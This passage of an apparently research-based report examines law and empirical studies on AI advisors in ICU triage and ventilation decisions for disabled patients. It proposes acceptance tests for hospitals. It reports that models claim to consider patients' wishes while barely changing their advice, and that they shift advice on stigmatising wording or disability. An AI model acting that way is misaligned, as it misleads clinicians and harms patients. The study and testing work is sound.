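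The rule on decision support tools, section 92.210, also remains in force. In October 2025 a court in Mississippi struck down parts of the Section 1557 regulations that dealt with gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists those parts, and section 92.210 is not among them. In June 2026 HHS said it would continue to enforce the protections against disability discrimination.

Protection against racial bias may be weaker. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new HHS rule under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits race discrimination in federally funded programmes. HHS will no longer find discrimination under Title VI merely because a neutral policy has worse effects on one racial group. One such policy would be a triage rule that gave Black patients lower priority because SOFA overestimated their risk. The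 change does not apply to disability.

### Germany

In December 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a complaint by disabled people who feared that doctors would pass them over if intensive care ran out. Germany's constitution states that nobody may be disadvantaged because of disability. The court held that parliament had failed in its duty to protect disabled people in triage, and ordered it to act without delay. The judges did not object to ranking patients by their chance of surviving the current illness, but they were concerned that doctors might assume that a disability meant poor prospects, or consider how long a patient would live afterwards.

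Parliament responded in 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. Doctors could rank patients only by their current and short-term chance of survival, and could not use disability, frailty, age or quality of life as criteria. Two specialists had to agree on each decision, and doctors could not take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. Under this law, the invented patient would have had priority over the man with a 50% chance of survival.

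Doctors then challenged the law, arguing that it interfered with their professional freedom. The court declared the triage rules void in a decision published in November 2025, because the federal parliament had no power to make them. That power belongs mainly to the 16 states. The court did not decide that the criteria were wrong, and the constitution still protects disabled patients. But a hospital can no longer rely on section 5c and must check whether its state has passed a replacement.

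### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk. Annex III lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their data for bias, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. A hospital that uses a high-risk system must follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the system, keep its logs and tell patients that it is used in decisions about them. Public hospitals must also assess the likely effects on fundamental rights before first using the system.

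Under the original Act, these duties applied from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a hospital should check the date in the current consolidated text of the Act.

The Annex III entry clearly covers software that sorts patients arriving at an emergency department. It may also cover software that allocates intensive care beds to patients already in hospital, but this is less certain. An advisor that only recommends treatment for one patient is probably not a triage system, but it may still be high-risk as a medical device, and different dates apply to such devices. The Act does not specify who should get the last bed. Even if a supplier met all its documentation duties for a system that ranks patients by QALYs, the hospital would still have to justify the ranking under discrimination law.

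### The UK

Under the Equality Act 2010, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, a hospital may not treat a patient worse because of her disability. It also may not treat her worse because of something that results from the disability, unless it can show that this is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The invented patient needs help with washing because of her muscular dystrophy. If a triage tool gives her six or seven points for that help, the hospital would have to justify them. Saving as many lives as possible is a legitimate aim, but the points serve it only if they predict survival in people like her. The hospital must also make reasonable adjustments, which could include working out what she scores when she is well.

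Public bodies must consider a policy's effects on equality before they adopt it, and they cannot leave this to a supplier. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled against a police force that used facial recognition software without taking reasonable steps to find out whether it was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept details of its training data confidential. An NHS hospital has the same duty, so it should check any assurance from a supplier that an advisor is fair to disabled patients.

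The Human Rights Act 1998 adds rights to life, to respect for private life, and to enjoy both without discrimination. The duty to consult patients about DNACPR notices comes from the right to private life. In *R (Tracey) v Cambridge University Hospitals* (2014), doctors had not consulted Janet Tracey, who had lung cancer and a broken neck, before putting a notice on her record. The Court of Appeal held that doctors must normally involve the patient. They may skip the discussion if it would probably cause the patient physical or psychological harm, but not merely because it might be distressing. Patients still cannot insist on resuscitation that their doctors believe will not work.

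If the patient lacks capacity, doctors must consult her family or carers where this is practicable and appropriate. In *Winspear v City Hospitals Sunderland* (2015), a doctor recorded a do-not-resuscitate notice for Carl Winspear, a 28-year-old man with cerebral palsy, at about three in the morning without contacting his mother. The High Court found a breach of his rights. A prediction that resuscitation would fail may help a doctor explain the decision, but it cannot replace consulting the family or carers.

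### What a hospital must be able to show

| Law | Evidence the hospital should have | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| US | A list of tools that use disability as an input, and what staff did about each; proof that no weight for disability reduced the value of added years; an individual medical reason for each refusal | Whether a disability that modestly lowers short-term survival may lower priority |
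| Germany | Proof that disability did not count against a patient, and the medical basis for each survival estimate | What each state will put in place of section 5c |
| EU | The supplier's instructions, the names of trained overseers, logs, notices to patients and, for public hospitals, a rights assessment | Whether "emergency triage" includes allocating intensive care beds |
| UK | An equality assessment made before use, the hospital's own check for bias, adjustments to scores, and records of DNACPR conversations | How accurate a score must be to justify ranking disabled patients lower |

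Courts have had few chances to apply these rules to an AI advisor. HHS wrote in 2024 that Section 504 already covers discrimination through AI, but that it needed more information before giving detailed guidance. The Hickson case may clarify how far US law governs bedside decisions, but it involved no AI advisor, and Michael Hickson died four years before HHS wrote the new regulations.

If the invented patient complained, the hospital would have to reconstruct the decision, using the version of the advisor, the information entered about her, the recommendation and the name of the doctor who accepted or rejected it. A note that "the system advised against ventilation" would not show whether the reason was the condition of her lungs or her use of a wheelchair.

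## What tests of language models show

The invented patient's doctor could describe her case to a language model and add that she loves her life and wants the tube. If the model would have given the same advice without that sentence, her account has made no difference, even if the answer mentions it sympathetically.

### Do a patient's stated values change the advice?

Basu (2026) tested this in *The Value Sensitivity Gap* with two cases based on the records of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

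Each case had 13 versions. One stated no preferences, and the other 12 each added a statement from the patient. The statements formed opposing pairs on six subjects: quality versus length of life, risk, cost, the burden of treatment, natural versus conventional treatment, and how much the patient wanted to decide for herself. GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 answered every version once, for a total of 104 trials.

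The models recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was, from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). Basu used four measures.

- The default value orientation is the model's rating when the patient states no preferences.
- The value sensitivity index is the average change from that rating when the patient does state a preference, divided by 4, the largest change the scale allows.
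- The directional concordance rate is the share of statements for which the rating moved in the expected direction. It covers only eight of the 12 statements. For example, a patient who puts quality of life first should get less aggressive advice.
- The value acknowledgment rate is how often the model reported taking the patient's values into account.

| Model | Default rating | Average change in points | Share of the possible change | Moved as expected |
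|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 16% | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 18% | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 13% | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 27% | 8 of 8 |

All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but they changed their ratings by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average, or 13% to 27% of the possible change. The paper's text gives 3% to 7%, apparently because Basu divided by 4 twice.

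The models acknowledged the patient's preferences every time, but they had been instructed to take preferences into account, and the answer form included a true-or-false field for whether they had done so. A doctor therefore learns very little from the statement "I have considered the patient's wishes" about whether those wishes affected the advice.

The averages, however, understate how responsive the models were. They include four statements, such as a wish to hear all the options, that gave the models no clear reason to recommend more or less aggressive treatment. The starting point also matters, because a model that starts at 2 can rise by three points but fall by only one. When the patient wanted to live as long as possible despite side effects, Claude and Gemini moved from 2 to 4. When the patient put quality of life first, Claude moved by half a point and Gemini did not move. A model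 that is already close to recommending against the tube might therefore respond strongly if the invented patient asks for it and hardly at all if she refuses it.

The experiment is too small to settle much. It used two cases, neither about ventilation, and collected one answer per version. The models also rated their own advice, and no clinician judged whether the recommended treatments really differed. Basu describes it as a pilot and plans a larger study with 20 to 30 cases and a panel of clinicians.

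Basu also tried six ways of making GPT-5.2 more responsive, using only the case with chest discomfort.

| Added instruction | Share of the possible change | Moved as expected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 4 of 8 |
| List the patient's values first | 15% | 4 of 8 |
| Score each option against several criteria | 23% | 5 of 8 |
| State your own default leaning first | 23% | 5 of 8 |
| Explain what you would advise if the values were the opposite | 23% | 4 of 8 |
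| Follow examples of how values should change advice | 23% | 4 of 8 |
| Have a second pass check the advice against the values | 17% | 4 of 8 |

The best results were a gain of one statement out of eight, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The second pass could not have helped, because Basu recorded the criticisms it produced but never used them to revise the advice. Listing the patient's values first, which is probably what many developers would try, did not improve the results.

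Chandak and colleagues rewrote the sentences that expressed values in their 50 dilemmas, each of which offers two medically reasonable options, and gave the new versions to three models. Rewording these sentences without changing their meaning changed the recommendation less than 9% of the time, compared with 3% when the researchers repeated the original case. Reversing the values changed it 23% of the time. The models were therefore responding to the meaning of these sentences, but they still gave the same recommendation about three-quarters of the time when the values were reversed. That isn't always a mistake, since other facts in a case may be more important.

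### Giving the model explicit priorities

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues found in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) that some newer models follow priorities closely when the instructions state them precisely. They used 1,248 versions of cases in which a model decided whether to send someone to an emergency department. The model estimated the probability that the patient needed emergency care in one query and made the decision in another, sometimes after being told that, for example, missing an emergency was ten times as serious as sending someone unnecessarily.

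If missing an emergency is *r* times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the model should send the patient when

probability of an emergency > 1/(1 + *r*)

The threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, when *r* is 10, and about 91% when *r* is 1/10. Yamin and colleagues could therefore infer the ratio a model seemed to be using from its decisions and compare it with the ratio in the instruction. GPT-5.4 followed the instruction closely. Claude Fable 5 shifted in the right direction but less than the instruction implied, especially when the ratio was extreme.

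Yamin and colleagues also examined triage when nobody states a priority. An earlier study had found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recognised only 48% of clear emergencies, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro caught 94% to 100%, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%. GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health, also ranked the cases well by urgency, so the researchers conclude that much of the service's failure came from an unstated preference for avoiding unnecessary visits, though they could not reproduce the service exactly.

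These results are more encouraging than Basu's, partly because the models are newer and partly because "ten times as serious" is more precise than "quality of life matters more". But the priorities came from a clinical service, not a patient. The invented patient's doctor could similarly tell the model that the patient rates her usual life at 0.90 and life with a tracheostomy at 0.60. Yamin and colleagues did not test whether a model would use such figures correctly.

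### One answer where physicians disagree

Patients often leave their values unstated, and then the advice depends more on the model's own leanings. To measure these, Chandak and colleagues tagged each option in their dilemmas according to whether it promotes (+1), violates (−1) or does not affect (0) each of four values: autonomy, or respecting the patient's wishes; beneficence, or doing good; nonmaleficence, or avoiding harm; and justice. Subtracting the second option's tags from the first option's gives a difference *d* for each value. The method then finds the weights *w* that best explain a model's choices across all 50 cases:

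log-odds of choosing the first option = the sum of *w* × *d* over the four values

Suppose a patient refuses a treatment that would probably help her. Accepting the refusal promotes autonomy and violates beneficence, and pressing her to reconsider does the opposite, so *d* is 2 for autonomy and −2 for beneficence. If a model's weights are 0.8 for autonomy and 0.3 for beneficence, the log-odds of accepting the refusal are 2 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.3 = 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 73%. Finally, the method converts the four weights into shares that add up to 100%.

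Autonomy had a 43.7% share in the group profile of the 25 physicians. GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro were unusually far from that profile, with autonomy shares of only 6.1% to 12.8%. If the invented patient's wishes conflicted with another value, these models would be less likely than most of the physicians to choose what she wanted.

The exact shares are less reliable than the comparison with physicians. When other physicians retagged the cases, pairs agreed on only 59% of the tags. With the new tags, only six of the 12 models kept the same top value, though the order of the models by distance from the physicians stayed largely the same. The physicians used for comparison were volunteers, mainly from US academic medical centres, and a different panel might have valued autonomy less.

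A reader could not tell from the models' explanations how fixed the advice was. On average, the models covered 86% of the relevant values on each side of a dilemma before making a recommendation, but they usually made the same recommendation every time they were given that dilemma. When the researchers removed the instruction to choose one of the two options, about 99% of the answers still recommended one.

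This consistency matters more as more patients use the same model. If 1,000 patients face a dilemma that splits physicians 55 to 45, and each sees one physician, about 550 will hear one recommendation and 450 the other. If each then consults a second physician chosen at random, about half will hear both (2 × 0.55 × 0.45 ≈ 0.50). But if all 1,000 ask a model that always gives the same answer, they will all hear the same recommendation, even if they ask again.

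If the hospital offers more than one model, a different model might provide the second opinion, since Chandak and colleagues found no evidence that the 12 models' values varied less than the physicians'.

### Who gets the kidney?

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which of two patients who needed the same kidney should get it. Earlier studies had asked people to choose between the same pairs of patients.

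When the patients differed in only one respect, the models usually agreed with most people that the younger patient or the lighter drinker should get the kidney. The models and people disagreed more when the younger patient was also the heavier drinker. People generally put age ahead of drinking habits, while many of the models did the reverse. DeepSeek's models chose the younger patient regardless of health or drinking habits. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents, the opposite of what most people chose.

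Each model's answers also varied less than the answers of different people. About 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of each model's answers. People often chose to toss a coin when the researchers offered that option, but the models seldom did.

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), a later study by three of the same researchers, most models did the opposite and left the choice to chance. The researchers tested 12 models, some both with and without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering. One patient had a history of heavy drinking, drug use or smoking that might have contributed to the kidney disease, and the other did not.

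| | Chose the patient without the history |
|---|---|
| People | 67.6% |
| Models without extended reasoning | 24.7% |
| Models with extended reasoning | 9.4% |

In a related set of cases, the models rated patients' responsibility for the behaviour in their history at 4.43 out of 5, almost the same as people's 4.42. But they rated letting that behaviour decide who got the kidney as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 against 3.9. The models' judgments were also much more lenient than people's when the patient had no way of knowing the risks.

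Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast with the earlier study, by Dickerson and colleagues, to the cases. Their two patients differed only in a behaviour that, according to the description, had no medical effect on the transplant, and most models would not use that difference to decide. The patients in the earlier study differed in ways that the models would use, such as age. Hosseini and colleagues also tested newer models, which may explain part of the change.

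Neither study included disabled patients, and their results suggest different outcomes for the invented patient. A model might treat her muscular dystrophy as an unfair reason to prefer the 45-year-old man and leave the choice to chance. But Dickerson and colleagues found that, in some of the harder cases, models gave more weight than people did to how many years a transplant would add. Such a model could favor the man because he can expect to live 30 more years and she can expect 15. Her chance of getting the ventilator could then depend on whether the description included life expectancy.

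Training can make a model's choices more like people's. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions, and the best one's accuracy at predicting people's choices rose from 58% to 77%. When tossing a coin was an option, the models learned to choose it more often, but mostly in cases where people had not. Matching the public's choices is not a good enough goal for a hospital, because the public prefers patients who never smoked or drank heavily, and the hospital's published triage rule might reject that preference. A model that helps with an allocation decision needs to follow that rule, even when its own choices or the public's would differ.

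### Expensive care for rare diseases

The invented patient's disease is rare, and care for rare diseases can be very expensive. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, on 208 choices between options that served different values. They report that every model favored justice more than any other value, choosing the option that served it in 57% to 70% of the cases where it was at stake.

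"Justice" could mean several things in these cases, including giving priority to the sickest patients or correcting for poor access to care. The models most often favored what the researchers call equal distribution. As they define it, this involves asking whether a therapy that costs, for example, $2 million a year is justifiable when it takes up a disproportionate share of the budget. For someone with a rare disease, this preference may therefore mean a recommendation against paying for treatment.

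The recommendations also varied with who was making the decision. In the GPT models, the odds of choosing the option that respected autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual was deciding as when a committee was. If the chance were 30% in a committee's case, it would be about 71% in an individual's. The models may defer to whoever has authority, or the difference may come from the cases themselves. Zhao and colleagues compared different cases, not the same case with a different decision-maker, and the committee cases were more often about sharing resources. All the cases began as drafts by GPT-4.1, so they may reflect the kinds of dilemma that model tends to write.

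If the models' advice does depend on who is deciding, a model might advise the invented patient and the hospital's funding committee differently about the same ventilator. That could be appropriate, because the patient is choosing her treatment while the committee is deciding how to allocate resources. It would be a problem if the committee then presented its recommendation to her as advice about what was best for her.

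### Does mentioning a disability make the answers worse?

In *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) asked 21 models 234 ordinary questions on subjects that included health care, education and finance. They then asked each question again about people with nine kinds of disability. Another language model graded the answers for accuracy, relevance, completeness and clarity. Depending on the model, mentioning a disability lowered the grade by at least 5% in 23% to 57% of comparisons. The figure was 29% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 49% for GPT-4o. Some mistakes were basic. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, suggested text-to-speech software for people with hearing impairments.

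On two measures of tone, the answers about disabled people were more negative in 47% to 62% of comparisons. Random variation alone would produce a figure of about 50%, which weakens this evidence. An answer about a disability may also need more negative words to describe the difficulties. Panda and colleagues found a statistically significant average drop in both tone and quality when they asked Llama 3.1 8B about visual impairments, so chance does not explain everything. But they did not test treatment recommendations, and a model could recommend the tube or advise against it whether it wrote gloomily or warmly about muscular dystrophy.

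Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2025) looked more directly at treatment in *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*. In July 2024, they gave 84 pairs of scenarios to GPT-4o. The patients in each pair differed only in ethnicity, age or diagnosis. One pair asked whether to prescribe opioids to a dying patient in severe pain, who was 30 in one version and 90 in the other. Three palliative care physicians graded the answers, and the most common fault they reported was that an answer might lead someone to withhold care.

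In the study by Akhras and colleagues, at least one of the three physicians saw bias in 57% of the pairs, but a majority saw it in only 15%. Because the physicians agreed so little, the study is better evidence that GPT-4o sometimes gave worrying answers than of how often it did. The researchers did not vary disability, and GPT-4o is now several generations old.

### A few words in the notes

Doctors' wording can also affect a model's advice. For *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote neutral notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain. They then inserted as many as 21 phrases that doubted, blamed or disparaged the patient, without changing any test result. For example, "still has 10/10 pain" became "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'".

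All nine models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, tended to recommend less treatment after reading the judgmental notes. A single judgmental sentence could change the advice, and adding more increased the effect. Giving the models more time to reason helped somewhat. Asking them to rewrite the notes in neutral language first worked less well.

Huang and colleagues gave higher scores to more comprehensive treatment, which is not always better for the patient, so they cannot show that anyone would have been harmed. A separate study by Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center, published in *npj Digital Medicine*, used real patients' outcomes. Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* that the researchers took emergency records from two US hospitals and paired patients who looked equally ill on arrival, where only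 one patient in each pair later got worse. They had several models choose which patient to prioritise, first from neutral records and then after adding one detail about the patient who later got worse.

In a study of 221,556 comparisons, models given neutral records picked the right patient well above chance. Describing that patient as a frequent user of the emergency department switched the choice to the wrong patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Stigmatising wording led to wrong choices more often than neutral wording of the same fact, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Adding race, language or insurance status had no consistent harmful effect. Results varied widely between models, so the highest figures are not typical of every model.

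Both problems could affect the invented patient. Someone with weak breathing muscles may come to the emergency department often, and her notes may say so. Her own account may also reach the model through a sceptical doctor. "She says her life is good and wants the tube" and "she insists that her life is good and is demanding the tube" report the same wishes, but a model may give less weight to the second. Huang and colleagues tested doubts about symptoms such as pain, not about how patients value their lives, so their findings make this plausible but don't show it.

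### Disability and the patient's wishes in the same case

The invented patient's wishes contradict what many people expect someone with her disability to want. Each test in the table below varied a patient's disability, her wishes, or neither, but never both together.

| Study | Some of the newest models tested | Varied disability | Varied the patient's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu | GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | No | Yes |
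| Chandak and colleagues | GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 | No | Partly, by reversing the values in a case |
| Yamin and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 | No | No |
| Hosseini and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | No | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet | No | No |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet | No | No |
| Panda and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | No |

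Newer versions have replaced all the GPT and Claude models in the table. The results from Yamin and colleagues suggest that these versions may respond better to patients' wishes, but they may not necessarily have improved in other ways. The models that Huang and colleagues tested were newer than those in Basu's study, and judgmental notes still changed their advice.

Testing disability and wishes separately could miss the failure that matters most to the invented patient. Suppose a model gives disabled and non-disabled patients the same advice, rated 2 on Basu's scale, when they state no preference. When patients ask for everything possible, the rating rises to 4 for those who are not disabled but stays at 2 for those who are. A test that varied only disability, with no preference stated, would show no bias, and a test that varied only the wishes of non-disabled patients would show that the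 model responds to them. The problem would appear only if the test included disabled patients who asked for everything possible.

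## Specifying and checking an AI advisor

A hospital cannot assume that a language model's advice will change with the invented patient's wishes, or that it will change as much for her as for someone without a disability. Before using an advisor, the hospital should write down what the software must do and test it on cases that could reveal failures. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, proposes seven questions about any clinical AI tool. The first is which decision the tool changes, and the last is who is accountable when it fails, which hospitals should ideally settle before they deploy it.

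### What the advisor has to do

1. Name the decision. Every output starts with whether it concerns treatment or allocation. A member of staff confirms whether anyone else is waiting, because a computer's bed count can be wrong.
2. Give the probability, its uncertainty and the groups on which developers tested it, including how many patients had a similar disability.
3. Report the patient's account separately and in her own words, with the time she gave it. A summary such as "keen on treatment" already contains somebody's interpretation.
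4. Show how the advice would differ if she had other values.
5. Never substitute a public quality-of-life weight for hers. If she hasn't said how she feels about an outcome, the output leaves a gap and suggests a question.
6. Leave allocation to people. If another patient needs the same bed, the advisor gives medical facts to a triage team, which applies a published rule and answers for the result.

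Suppose the developers tested the survival model on 31 patients with neuromuscular disease, 19 of whom survived. The outputs for the invented patient might then look like this.

| | A bed is free | Two patients need the last bed |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Treatment. The nurse in charge confirmed at 15:10 that nobody else is waiting. | Allocation. The medical director declared a shortage at 15:10. |
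| Forecast | With the tube, 60% survive: 40% in her usual state and 20% with a permanent tracheostomy. With a mask only, 35% survive. | With the tube, 60% survive. |
| Uncertainty | 19 of 31 similar patients survived, which fits a true rate of 44% to 76%. | The same range crosses the rule's 50% limit. A specialist should check the forecast. |
| Her account, 14:20 today | "I want the tube. I want to go home and see my friends." She would try a ventilator day and night for some months. | She wants the tube. Her opinion of her life does not affect her priority. |
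| Advice | Offer the tube and record the limits she has set. | None. The triage team applies the published rule. |
| What would change this | If she would find life with a tracheostomy clearly worse than death, the mask might suit her better. | New medical facts could move her to another group. A refusal would take her out of the ranking. |
| Left out | Hospital costs, other patients, public ratings of disability | Costs, long-term life expectancy, public ratings of disability, help she needs when well |
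| Who decides | The patient, with her doctor | The triage team, with appeals to a named reviewer |

The forecast is precise enough for the treatment decision. Even if only 44% of patients like her survived with the tube, and a third of those survivors needed a tracheostomy, the tube would still suit her better by her own ratings (0.35 against 0.32 for the mask). But the forecast may not be precise enough for the allocation decision, because a 44% survival rate would put her in a lower priority group.

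### One recommendation or several options

A single recommendation is quick to read, and many frightened patients want one. A list of options can leave a breathless patient doing her doctor's job. However, a recommendation may settle the doctor's opinion before the patient has given hers, and a model that always favors the same choice will do this to every patient.

Chandak and colleagues discuss showing clinicians the answers of several models with different priorities. Someone would still have to choose the models and decide how much weight to give each answer, and each extra model adds cost and delay. The researchers consider it an open question whether the combined advice would be better.

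If the patient has explained what she would accept, a single recommendation based on her answer is more useful than a list of options. If she hasn't, the advisor should give a conditional recommendation, with the tube if she could live with a tracheostomy and perhaps the mask if she could not. Either way, her doctor should write down a provisional view before opening the advisor's.

### Cost, scarcity and whose side the advisor is on

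If the patient will have to pay, the advisor should be able to mention the price. A family facing years of nursing bills would want to know it, although some patients will refuse treatment they want so that their relatives don't bear the expense. The hospital's costs should not influence advice about what is best for the patient.

Deciding what to tell her is harder when beds are scarce. It would be more honest to tell her that the unit is nearly full, but she may then refuse the tube out of guilt. Staff should therefore ask what she wants without mentioning beds. If she is later refused a bed because of a shortage, a person should tell her why.

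*Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, an article for healthcare managers, shows how an advisor can serve someone other than the patient. In its example, a 60-year-old man has lower back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that is paid for each service recommends an MRI, while an insurer's system recommends waiting and trying physical therapy. Doctors could defend either recommendation, so the man cannot tell from the advice that money influenced it.

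The hospital can argue that it pays for the software, is responsible for its mistakes and has other patients to care for. An insurer can argue that needless scans raise everybody's premiums. These are good reasons to have a published policy on what the hospital offers or the insurer covers, but not to hide that policy inside advice to one person. If a treatment is unavailable, the output can give that as the reason, and the patient's doctor can look for it elsewhere. The advisor should therefore serve the patient in treatment decisions but follow the published rule in allocation decisions, because it cannot advocate for both patients when two need the same bed.

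### "Values In the Model" labels

The project on Responsible AI for Social and Ethical Healthcare (RAISE) has proposed that each clinical AI system carry a "Values In the Model" label to reveal such leanings. Basu compares it to the nutrition label on food. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* announces the paper on this proposal, led by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School.

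Developers would supply part of the label, such as whether they had trained the system to recommend more procedures. The rest would come from testing the system on a library of cases in which values conflict. In one case, a young woman in hospital with heart complications of anorexia refuses food supplements, and doctors must decide whether to feed her by tube against her will. Of the clinicians asked, 47% emphasised her autonomy and 53% emphasised preventing imminent harm. The 14 language models tested also disagreed with each other. Patients, insurers, ethicists and others would help build the library, so a label could show that a system usually agrees with most insurers but not with most patients.

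The label separates allocative values, which concern business models and the distribution of resources, from individual-care values, such as how much weight the system gives a patient's preferences and risk tolerance. For the invented patient's advisor, the allocative part might list a tendency to recommend fewer days in intensive care when the hospital receives a fixed payment per patient, and the individual-care part might list a tendency to recommend intubation unless the patient objects. A hospital could reject the advisor because of the first tendency and work around the second by always asking the patient about intubation.

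However, a label describes a tendency across many cases, so it cannot show whether today's advice suits this patient. It also doesn't show whether the system's values are acceptable. A hospital should not use a system that recommends less treatment for people with a low expected quality of life, even if the label describes that tendency accurately.

A single label may not fully describe a system. Basu found that GPT-5.2's default advice scored 4 out of 5 for aggressiveness in the heart case but 3 in the cancer case, and concluded that labels need separate entries for different fields of medicine. Developers may also train future models on the test cases, deliberately or not, so the library would need to be replaced regularly. According to Basu, the RAISE statement found that no existing organisation had all the expertise needed to run the scheme. Until one does, hospitals will have to do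 much of this testing themselves.

### What developers' principles promise

Under *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's model Claude should respect people's choices about their own lives, including dangerous ones, though it may express concern. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) similarly aims to maximise users' autonomy, and lets a model push back politely as long as it respects the user's final decision.

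These promises protect the user, who at the bedside is often the doctor. Anthropic's document distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude should follow from others whose interests it should only consider. If a doctor types in the case, the invented patient is in the second group. The hospital therefore has to specify in its instructions to the model that her account, not the doctor's preference, determines which outcomes count as good.

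Both companies also give considerable control to the business that builds a product on their model. In OpenAI's order of authority, that business outranks the user. OpenAI trusts that businesses with overly restrictive rules will lose customers in an open market, but a patient with pneumonia cannot compare hospitals to find a better advisor. The Model Spec bars models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI or other language model companies, but that ban does not mention hospitals or insurers.

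Anthropic lets businesses restrict what Claude discusses and have it withhold some information for commercial reasons, but they may not use Claude to deceive users harmfully or endanger their health. A hospital might therefore be able to stop Claude from volunteering that beds are short, but it could not properly have Claude tell the patient that ventilation was against her interests when the real reason for withholding it was the shortage.

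A hospital should not treat either document as evidence of what a model will do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec partly a target and acknowledges that the company's models do not yet fully match it. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge something similar about Claude. The documents also change, so a hospital should read the current version before relying on a particular rule. For example, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announce a revision on 18 August 2026.

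### An acceptance test

The test uses pairs of cases that are identical except for one detail. Clinicians and disabled people agree beforehand whether that detail should change the advice, and the hospital does not show the supplier the cases, so that nobody can train a model on them.

| What changes | First version | Second version | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her statement, in a treatment decision | She could live with a tracheostomy | She would find it far worse than death, and could not rely on doctors to stop | The advice moves from the tube to the mask |
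| An irrelevant disability, in a treatment decision | No disability | Uses a wheelchair after an old injury to the lower spine | The advice stays the same |
| Her rating of her life, in an allocation decision | "I love my life" | "My life is all right" | Her priority stays the same |

Muscular dystrophy would be a bad choice for the second row, because weak breathing muscles can lower the chance of survival. The hospital should also combine the first two rows by writing four versions of each case, pairing each statement with and without the disability. Separate tests could miss an advisor that follows patients' wishes only when the patients have no disability.

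Passing a small test proves little. If the advisor gets a fraction *f* of such pairs wrong, the chance that it passes *n* independent pairs in a row is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n*

| Independent pairs, no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
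|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

In a hospital that made 1,000 similar decisions a year, an advisor with a perfect score on 60 pairs could still make up to about 50 errors, and one with a perfect score on 300 pairs could make up to about 10. One failure in 300 pairs would raise the upper limit on the error rate from 1.0% to 1.6%.

The hospital needs 300 pairs of each kind, because a combined score can hide failures on one kind. An advisor that ignored patients would pass every disability pair, and one that agreed with everything they said would pass every pair in which only the statement changes. The pairs must also be independent. If the hospital rewrites 10 pairs in six ways each, and all versions of a pair pass or fail together, it has only 10 independent results, and a perfect score is consistent with a failure rate of 26%.

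A model's advice can also change by chance. Chandak and colleagues found that models changed their recommendation about 3% of the time when given the same case again. At that rate, 300 pairs in which the advice should stay the same would produce about nine changes that had nothing to do with disability. The hospital should run each version of a case several times and compare the most common answers. It should also report how often the answers varied, because a real patient may get only one answer.

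### Failures and their signs

| Failure | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement without effect | The output mentions her wishes, but the advice would be the same without them | Reverse her wishes and compare the recommended treatment, ignoring the explanation |
| Agreement with whatever was said last | The advice follows the latest speaker | Put her statement before and then after a sceptical doctor's comment, without adding any facts |
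| Hidden rationing | The advice becomes more cautious as the unit fills up, although the output calls it a treatment decision | Change only the number of free beds, keeping at least one free and nobody waiting |
| Clinicians deferring to the score | Staff accept nearly all advice, quickly and in the advisor's own words | Include wrong advice in training cases and count how often staff accept it |

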